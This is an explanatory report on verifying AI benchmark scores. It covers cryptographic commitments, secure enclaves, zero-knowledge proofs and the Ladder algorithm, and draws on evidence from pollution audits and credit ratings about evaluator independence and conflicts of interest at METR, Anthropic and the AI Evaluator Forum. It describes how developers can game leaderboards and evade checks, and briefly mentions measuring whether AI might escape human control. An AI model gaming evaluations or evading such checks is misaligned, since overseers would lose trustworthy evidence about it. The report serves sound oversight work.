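1. Ana generates 128 random bits, which take up 32 characters, and writes a line containing Ana's name, the question number, "70%" and the random value.
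2. Before the deadline, Ana publishes the hash of the whole line.
3. After the deadline, Ana publishes the line itself. Anyone can hash it and check that the result matches.

The rival would now have to try each of the 101 forecasts with each of 2^128 random values, or about 3.4 × 10^40 combinations. At a billion billion guesses a second, that would take about 10^15 years. Without the name in the line, a rival could publish a copy of Ana's hash and, once she had revealed the line, claim to have made the same forecast.

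Even with commitments, Ana can seal one forecast of 5% and another of 95%, then open only the one that scores better. To prevent this, the organiser has to accept only one commitment per person for each question and give the worst possible score to anyone who fails to open theirs.

Operators can seal test questions in the same way. *IBIB* publishes a fingerprint of its files. An operator could also give each question its own fingerprint and random value, then reveal one disputed question while keeping the rest secret. If Epoch AI had done this for FrontierMath in 2024, it could now publish the 12 problems it removed, and readers could confirm these were the originals and judge the errors for themselves. If the operator also seals the models' answers, anyone can recalculate the scores once it reveals everything. Readers would still have to trust that nobody saw the questions early, that the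 answers came from the named model, and that there were no other runs.

An encrypted file can do much the same job as a hash. For an earlier round of First Proof, 11 mathematicians contributed problems from their own research. Scientific American reported that they uploaded encrypted proofs, which were due to unlock on 13 February 2026. The encryption hid the proofs from the AI systems and made it hard for the mathematicians to change them after seeing the systems' output.

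### What the developer sees

Testing a closed model normally means sending every question to its developer's service. Truong and colleagues point out that the company can store every word and may later train on it, whereas people who sit the SAT remember little of it. A commitment can't prevent this, because it only shows that the questions have not changed.

ARC Prize splits its puzzles into three sets to address this problem. The first is public, so anyone can practise on it. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, it has 25 environments, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize uses the second, "semi-private" set to test leading models through their developers' services, and keeps the third fully private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports top scores only on the two hidden sets, and calls the private one "theoretically free from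 leakage".

The design is largely public, in Truong and colleagues' sense of the word. For ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, ARC Prize reports that at least two members of the public solved each task it kept, so readers know the hidden puzzles are solvable.

Developers must agree not to retain the semi-private tasks, but ARC Prize acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time". Outsiders can't check whether a company has deleted its records, so ARC Prize also releases a new version of the test about once a year, which limits how long a leak is useful.

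Using each question only once would help more. If developers don't see a question until their finished model answers it, they can't use that question to improve the score. But good questions take a lot of work to write.

### Secure hardware

A developer could avoid seeing the questions by giving the evaluator a copy of the model, but companies rarely let their most valuable models out of their hands. An *enclave* offers a way round this. It is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. A test in an enclave works roughly like this:

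1. The chip maker builds a secret key into every chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads and signs the result. This signed statement is an *attestation*.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
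5. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and wipes its memory.

If the attestation also includes hashes of the model and the questions, outsiders can verify that the model got that score on those questions without seeing either. Such an attestation would have made Meta's switch of Llama 4 Maverick versions easy to prove, since anyone could have hashed the version Meta released and found that the hash did not match the one in the attestation.

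In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's cloud. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that they compressed to fit. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The paper's figure of 21.7 times matches its test on an ordinary processor without an enclave, so much of the extra cost came from doing without a GPU.

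The prototype was also slow, at 1.84 tokens per second. Running GPQA's 448 questions at 4,096 tokens each would take more than 11 days and cost about $106. Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, from 58.9% uncompressed on the GPU to 51.4% compressed in the enclave.

GPUs with their own enclaves have removed most of this overhead. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report a pilot that tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an Nvidia H100, using prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. They put the extra computation at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not the pilot. They say the pilot was the first use of this technology to protect both one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute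 used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of data.

The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the chip maker and the cloud provider work together against the user. Here Google owned the model, provided the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators depended on the company they were hiding the questions from. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

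The evaluators also could not inspect all the software. The plan was to let each side hide parts of its code if those parts used only approved functions that can't send data out, but rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition was too much work for the pilot. Trask and colleagues disclose this and say AVERI, the institute that ran the AILuminate test, accepted it. AVERI's staff also graded the outputs themselves, so the hardware protected the prompts but did not prove that the grades were right.

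Enclaves can also fail. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on them, and suggest repeating a test on chips from different makers so that readers can choose which result to believe. But each extra chip gives an attacker another chance to steal the model or the questions.

The largest models don't fit on a single chip. Storing a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at one byte each would take at least 13 H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that encrypts the links between several GPUs and lets outsiders verify the whole setup. Trask and colleagues still list spreading a test across many machines as future work. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

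### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs or relying on a trusted chip. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying test results as one of the three main uses of these proofs in AI.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could prove which model produced a set of answers. The developer publishes a hash of the model's parameters. For each question, it then publishes the model's answer and a proof that a model with that hash produced the answer. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score. The developer could later use the same kind of proof to show that a customer's answer came from the same model.

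This method hides the model but not the questions, because the developer needs them to produce the proofs. An operator with a secret test would have to wait until the developer had published the model's hash before revealing the questions. The developer could not train the committed model on them, but it would know the questions from then on.

Proving a model's output takes far more computation than running the model, although the amount needed is falling quickly. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a 16-token passage for the large version of GPT-2 took 526 seconds on an ordinary processor. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, also describes a competing system, Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles the 400.7-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song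 (2026) aims to prove the answers of commercial services without changing how they run their models.

| System | Method | Model | Cost | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Enclave without a GPU | Llama 3.1 8B | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Model and questions |
| Trask and colleagues | Enclave with a GPU | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% extra computation (Nvidia's figure) | Model and questions |
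| Sable | Proof | Qwen2.5-32B | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | Nothing reliably |
| FlashProve | Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Model |
| FlashProve-Next | Zero-knowledge proof | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time per proof | Model and hidden prompts |

At Sable's price, proving 448 answers of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $29 and take 11.5 hours on one GPU, so cost is no longer the main obstacle for a medium-sized open model. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a model's parameters. A company would reach that number after about 42 such tests.

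Sable also requires a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers, because ordinary calculations can come out slightly differently from one run to the next. This version's next-token predictions matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The proven score applies only to the whole-number version, which customers don't use unless the company sells it too.

FlashProve handles models closest in size to the leading ones, but by default each of its proofs checks only one new token. An optional setting checks a whole reply to a looser standard. Neither system would by itself cover a test in which the model uses software tools, because somebody would also have to verify what the tools did.

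An auditor could save money by demanding proofs for only some answers. Suppose a company has committed to all 448 answers and faked 22 to gain about five points. An auditor who picks 45 answers at random would catch at least one fake about 91% of the time, for less than $3 at Sable's price. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies random checks within a single answer. The system commits to every step of the model's calculation but reveals only a few. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older method. But each check reveals some of the model's parameters.

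### The Ladder algorithm

A correct score can still mislead if an entrant has used earlier scores to tune its model to the test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to do this without any skill. An entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers do well on the leaderboard's hidden questions but no better than chance on new ones. On an ordinary leaderboard, this false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions.

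The Ladder algorithm limits what entrants learn from each submission. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

- If a submission's error rate is below the best published rate by more than a set margin η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, publish the previous best rate again.

If the margin is one percentage point and the published error rate is 30%, a submission with an error rate of 29.2% leaves the published rate unchanged, but one with 28.7% lowers it to 29%. Each change lowers the published rate by at least a point, so it can change only about 100 times, however many submissions an entrant makes. The entrant therefore learns little about the hidden answers.

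Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the published figure will very probably differ from the true error rate of the entrant's best submission by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This holds even if the entrant bases every submission on all the earlier results. Because the number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, thousands of extra submissions increase the bound slightly.

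This guarantee is too weak to be useful at the size of real benchmarks. With 448 questions and 27 submissions, the theorem guarantees only that the published figure is within about 40 points of the true value, with 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take roughly 250,000 questions.

The method does much better in practice than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt tried the random-guessing attack on 4,000 hidden answers and found only a small bias. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the top ten stayed almost the same as under the usual method. They used a version that sets its own margin, equal to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far. On a 448-question test, that margin would be about 1.5 points for two models that differ in correctness on a tenth of the questions.

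The Ladder can't stop a company from choosing among privately tested variants, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena, because the scores it would withhold never reach the public leaderboard. Arena could also apply the Ladder to private results, but companies could still compare variants on their own users. Some of the luck in a best-of-27 score would also remain because, as Blum and Hardt prove, no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), even if the entrant chooses all its models in advance.

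Giving each entrant its own Ladder also assumes that each entrant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a company had 27 accounts, the test would need to be 27 times as long.

### Registering every run and repeating the scoring

*LLM Olympiad* (2026), which argues for a "sealed exam" for AI models, notes that even when a benchmark's questions are secret, companies can test on it privately and disclose only favourable results.

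An operator could register every run before it starts by logging hashes of the model, the questions and the settings, then add the score afterwards. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, deleting or changing an old entry alters every later hash, and anyone who has kept a copy of a recent hash will notice. Readers could then count a company's attempts and see which ones it abandoned.

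The weak point is a run that nobody registers. An enclave could solve part of this problem by keeping the questions locked until the public log has confirmed the new entry. Otherwise, a company that hosts the enclave could stop a disappointing run before it left any record, because the host can switch the enclave off in the arrangement that Trask and colleagues describe. Even a perfect log would not include tests that a company ran on its own imitation of the benchmark.

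A second organisation can also repeat the scoring. Grading the stored answers again costs less than running the model again and would reveal a biased judge or a wrong answer key. Running the model again could also reveal favourable settings or a lucky run. ARC Prize does this to check developers' claims, and recognises a score as verified only if the model has taken the hidden test through its official process. To check an operator's own scores, the second organisation would have to be independent of the operator as well as the developer.

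The two results will rarely match exactly. Solberg notes that small differences in how a computer groups its calculations can change a single token, which then changes everything the model writes after it. The organisations should agree beforehand on how large a difference they would investigate. If the second run also goes through the developer's service, it exposes the questions again, so a secret test needs either an enclave or new questions for the repeat.

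## What changing who pays did to auditors and rating agencies

Hashes, enclaves and repeat runs limit what an operator can do unnoticed, but the operator still earns its money from the companies it ranks. Pollution auditors and credit-rating agencies have long been paid in a similar way, and researchers have measured what happened when that changed.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors presumably had not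 taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the state regulator on 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. A lottery put about half of the plants under new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
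- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported about 85% of readings at these plants as within the legal limits, but the rechecks found only 56%. Under the new rules, auditors reported 67% and the rechecks found 62%. Measured by the gap between the two figures, false reports of compliance were about 80% lower under the new rules, at five percentage points instead of 29.

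Under the old rules, auditors had favoured readings that would not attract attention. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The new rules cut the auditors' share in that range to 39%, which was still higher than the rechecks' 14%.

Better auditors joining the scheme can explain at most part of the difference in reporting. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked at plants with and without the new rules, and these firms reported more violations where the new rules applied. However, when each reading is compared with its recheck, the difference within firms is no longer statistically significant.

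About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the other plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the other group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Those polluters had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for readings far above the limit.

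Nobody can tell from the experiment how much each part contributed, because every plant in the scheme got all of them. Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the plants in the scheme then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, with no such jump at the other plants. That suggests the bonus worked, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still misreport if nobody rechecked the work, and a lenient auditor would still attract more customers if auditors were not assigned at random.

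### A lottery for Italian auditors

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who appoints the auditor. One or three accountants check each Italian municipality's budget. The mayor's majority on the council used to choose them. Starting in December 2012, each municipality switched to a lottery when its existing auditor's three-year term ended, while the rules on auditors' pay stayed the same.

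*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared municipalities that switched early with those that switched later. The share of auditors who lived in the place they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share serving a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because municipalities collected more property tax.

Taking the choice of auditor away from the client can therefore matter even if the pay stays the same. But these results concern public finances, not the accuracy of audit reports, and Italian auditors also advise the municipalities they check. The lottery also brought in many new auditors, who account for much of the effect in small municipalities. Italy partly reversed the reform in 2019, when large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit board.

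### Bond ratings after the issuers began to pay

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Agencies originally sold ratings to investors. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that agencies began charging the issuers, the companies that borrow by selling bonds, at about the time cheap photocopying let subscribers pass ratings on. A leaderboard operator that tried to charge readers would face the same problem, since anyone can repeat a score.

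Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category, as if it had moved one bond in five up a full category. The increase saved issuers about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or an average of $51,000 a year in 1974.

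The rise occurred only in bonds with larger expected fees or lower credit quality, which Jiang and colleagues take as signs of a greater conflict of interest. The shift was too small to detect in a single bond, and researchers could detect it only because two agencies had rated the same bonds for years and one of them changed how it charged. Arena's move from grants to selling evaluations in 2025 would allow a similar comparison if its customer records were public.

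*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same switch as an improvement, even though ratings rose. Agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than those paid by investors, and their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher profits later. The suggested reason is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency private information. This could explain why ratings rose for weaker borrowers, about whom there may be more to learn, but it is a weaker explanation for why they rose where fees were higher. Better information and bias may both have played a part. AI evaluators face the same trade-off when a developer lets them test an unreleased model, because the relationship that lets them learn more could also bias them.

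Rating agencies would still have a conflict of interest if investors paid them again. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that investor-paid ratings can favour the positions clients hold, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduces this bias. A business that has built its products on one AI model might similarly prefer good news about that model.

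### More competition and heavier penalties

Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency, to test whether competition disciplined the agencies, as many policymakers had hoped. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. They found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch had grown more, and that ratings became less informative. In one of their estimates, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

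Becker and Milbourn's explanation is that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, which competition reduces. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such differences, for example by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone. They also cite a study of insurers which found that ratings became more informative because a second agency entered the market. The evidence does not support a general rule that more competitors make ratings better or worse.

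Competition could do more harm in AI scoring than in corporate bond rating, because AI companies choose which scores to advertise. Corporate borrowers had less opportunity to shop around, since S&P and Moody's rated almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer paid. Issuers of mortgage-backed and similar securities could avoid a rating by withholding information. AI developers can likewise avoid a score by withholding access to an unreleased model, but once the model is public, anyone can test it.

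In July 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, the US passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made it easier to sue or punish rating agencies for inaccurate ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) studied corporate bonds from 2006 to 2012 and concluded that agencies had protected themselves by giving lower ratings. The odds of a false warning, meaning a risky grade for a bond that did not default within a year, rose by 84%. But most risky bonds survive a year, so lower ratings would produce more false warnings almost automatically. Investors' reactions are better evidence. A downgrade reduced a bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the law and only 0.65% afterwards, which suggests that investors learned less from it.

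The effect was different for bonds issued by US states. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on…* (2018) found that S&P rated them higher after the law and that its ratings did not become less accurate. Penalties may therefore have made agencies more cautious in one market but not in another.

Congress also considered a remedy much closer to Gujarat's. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had to study whether a public body could assign agencies to rate structured finance products, such as bonds backed by mortgages. The SEC then had to set up such a system unless it found a better alternative. It reported to Congress in December 2012. According to the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable*, it held a public discussion in May 2013. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) still describes an industry in which clients pay for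 their own ratings.

The rating market also remains highly concentrated. Three agencies had more than 90% of it in 2008, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) put their share of revenue at 91%.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, although about 30% of the plants in the experiment did not submit one in a given year. A leaderboard operator has no such power, so an AI company that disliked its randomly chosen evaluator could refuse it access to an unreleased model.

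Random assignment also needs plenty of qualified auditors. In Gujarat, more firms volunteered than the scheme could use, and Italy had over 150,000 registered accountants. Far fewer organisations can run a demanding AI test, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where such start-up costs are high.

The small number of large AI companies also makes it harder to keep evaluators' funding independent of the companies they evaluate. No single factory could have bankrupted Gujarat's central pool, which the researchers had raised money to fill. If three or four AI developers supplied most of a pooled fund for evaluation, each could threaten to leave. The bond evidence suggests that bias would most likely favour the largest payers. But AI companies have a reason to object when an evaluator favours a rival, whereas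 a factory loses nothing when its neighbour gets a falsely clean report.

Rechecking works well for public tests of released models. It may work even better there than in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions could change between the audit and the recheck. Averaging many rechecks can also reveal a bias too small to see in any one of them. Suppose an operator adds 2 points to its customers' scores, and chance typically makes a recheck differ from the original by 3 points. One recheck couldn't distinguish the added points from chance, but the average difference across 36 rechecks would have a standard error of half a point, so the 2 points would stand out.

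Secret tests are harder to recheck than a factory's waste water, because running a test again on a developer's servers exposes the questions again. Taking another water sample doesn't spoil later samples.

Reputation probably protects readers less in AI benchmarking than in bond ratings. A bond eventually defaults or is repaid, which tests its rating. Even this was slow to discipline the agencies, because many bonds get their first rating 10 or 20 years before they mature. An AI score has no such final test. A buyer may notice that a model disappoints, but the cause could be the buyer's own task or prompt, and a newer model will usually have replaced it before anyone finds out which. The closest substitute is a new test by someone else, on questions that neither the operator nor the developer has seen.

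Dodd-Frank's effect on rating agencies is more relevant to safety tests than to leaderboards. An evaluator who could be sued for missing a dangerous ability would have reason to report danger too often, as the agencies apparently did with corporate bonds. A leaderboard operator has no equally safe choice, because moving one model down moves another up.

Forecasting is closer to the work of stock analysts, whom Becker and Milbourn contrast with rating agencies. Analysts make short-term predictions, so their mistakes are discovered quickly, and research has found that competition among them helps. Bad forecasts are also discovered within weeks or months, when the outcomes are known. Outcomes can also reveal a bad ruling if the question was clear, but they can't reveal a biased choice of questions.

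Gujarat's rechecks would be easy to copy for rulings, because the evidence is usually public and a closed question no longer needs to be kept secret. A second organisation could rule again on a random fifth of a tournament's questions, about 65 of the 327 that Metaculus asked in spring 2026. If an operator had made five dishonest rulings, the sample would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them.

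## Rules on who may evaluate, who appoints them and who pays

In Gujarat, a lottery chose the pollution auditors and a central pool paid them. By contrast, an AI company that wants an outside opinion on a new model normally picks the evaluator itself. It may also pay the evaluator or give it free use of its models, and it can often remove confidential material from the report before anyone else reads it. Since late 2025, evaluators, policy groups and governments have proposed rules on all three matters. Most of these rules concern safety assessments, which look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but leaderboard operators face the same pressures.

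### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published a standard called AEF-1. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR contributed to the standard, according to its *Careers* page. The evaluators therefore wrote their own rules. They know where an evaluation can go wrong, but they have a reason to avoid rules that would disqualify their own staff or turn away their donors.

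*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several clauses of AEF-1. The developer of the system under test must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and a checklist covers particular ones, such as staff who also work for the developer. AEF-1 also requires each evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.

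The forum went further on 18 September 2026 in an open letter about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. More than 100 people signed it at first, and the number later passed 200. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
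- Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies must not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering report, and its funding should be safe even then.
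- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable assessments.

The letter leaves the choice of evaluator to the company. It specifies protection against lawsuits and loss of funding, but not against a company that doesn't invite a critical evaluator back.

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That customer relationship looks like the kind of "other significant commercial business" the letter rules out. But Accenture has many other clients, so losing Anthropic's fee would hurt it less than it would hurt a small evaluator. Anthropic said that the money should come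 from a common pool or from government, and that it was paying because neither source existed yet.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

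METR meets the financial part of this better than Accenture does. Donations fund METR, although AI companies give it access and free tokens. Its first assessment under this arrangement came out on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment from Anthropic and used the free tokens mostly to analyse data.

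Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the forum's letter allows. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it used this right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it redacted this evidence because it could help other developers move faster. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

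In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. An evaluator that cared only about being invited back could have left that out. The disagreement is fairly mild, though, and outsiders can't settle it without the redacted evidence.

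It is also hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is worrying for safety, but it may please investors in a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement. On this view, even a perfectly independent evaluator would be a poor substitute for publishing the data. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra still sees a role for outside evaluators, but argues that safety standards can't develop if the evidence stays hidden.

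### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman's first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), maps the ties between AI companies, charities and the forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at the philanthropic organisation Longview, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Hedley now heads Guidelight, which Bak-Coleman describes as "ostensibly independent".

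Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money stood between them and their evaluators. The comparison is a fair test of how the arrangement looks, which is relevant because Bak-Coleman's argument is largely about public trust. The comparison doesn't show which direction any bias would take. A donor with shares in an AI company gains from a lenient report, but many of these charities give money because they fear AI could cause a catastrophe, so they might welcome an alarming one. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", could object to bias in either direction.

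METR had already faced a similar complaint in September. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and that no METR policy can change this.

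People involved in the forum replied to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1. In a second post on 3 December, Bak-Coleman listed gaps in AEF-1.

The checklist's most obvious gap is past and future jobs. It asks whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not about a job that ended last month or an offer for next month. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

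Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, while METR's checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's May 2026 risk report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people of falsehoods or manipulating them, contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

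The Anthropic example is less damaging to METR because Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures in the assessment. METR told readers about a conflict that the checklist would have missed. AEF-1's general clause on relevant conflicts arguably required this disclosure, so the fault lies more in the checklist than in the standard as a whole. But the clause lets evaluators decide what is relevant, and METR either decided that Cunningham's earlier job wasn't relevant or didn't consider it.

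Another gap concerns evaluators that have taken investment from a rival of the company they assess. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

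A rival's stake in an evaluator gives the evaluator a reason to be harsh, whereas the usual worry is that it will be lenient. The investment was public, so OpenAI presumably knew about it and accepted the risk. Readers would still struggle to tell whether a bad report on OpenAI was fair, though a good one would be unusually convincing.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, and that it can't address evaluators' desire to be invited back. The second problem is harder to solve by disclosure because every embedded evaluator that wants to continue its work has the same conflict, so declaring it doesn't help readers distinguish one evaluator from another.

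### Whether disclosure is enough

Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks its staff to write down the full details of any conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if those details were published. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest. The test is sensible, but METR itself decides what the reasonable outsider would think. Bak-Coleman applies the same test and reaches a less favourable answer.

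According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions, and nothing from the companies themselves. It refuses money that would give a funder control over what it publishes. It allows itself to do paid evaluations, which it would label as such, but had not done any when it last updated the policy.

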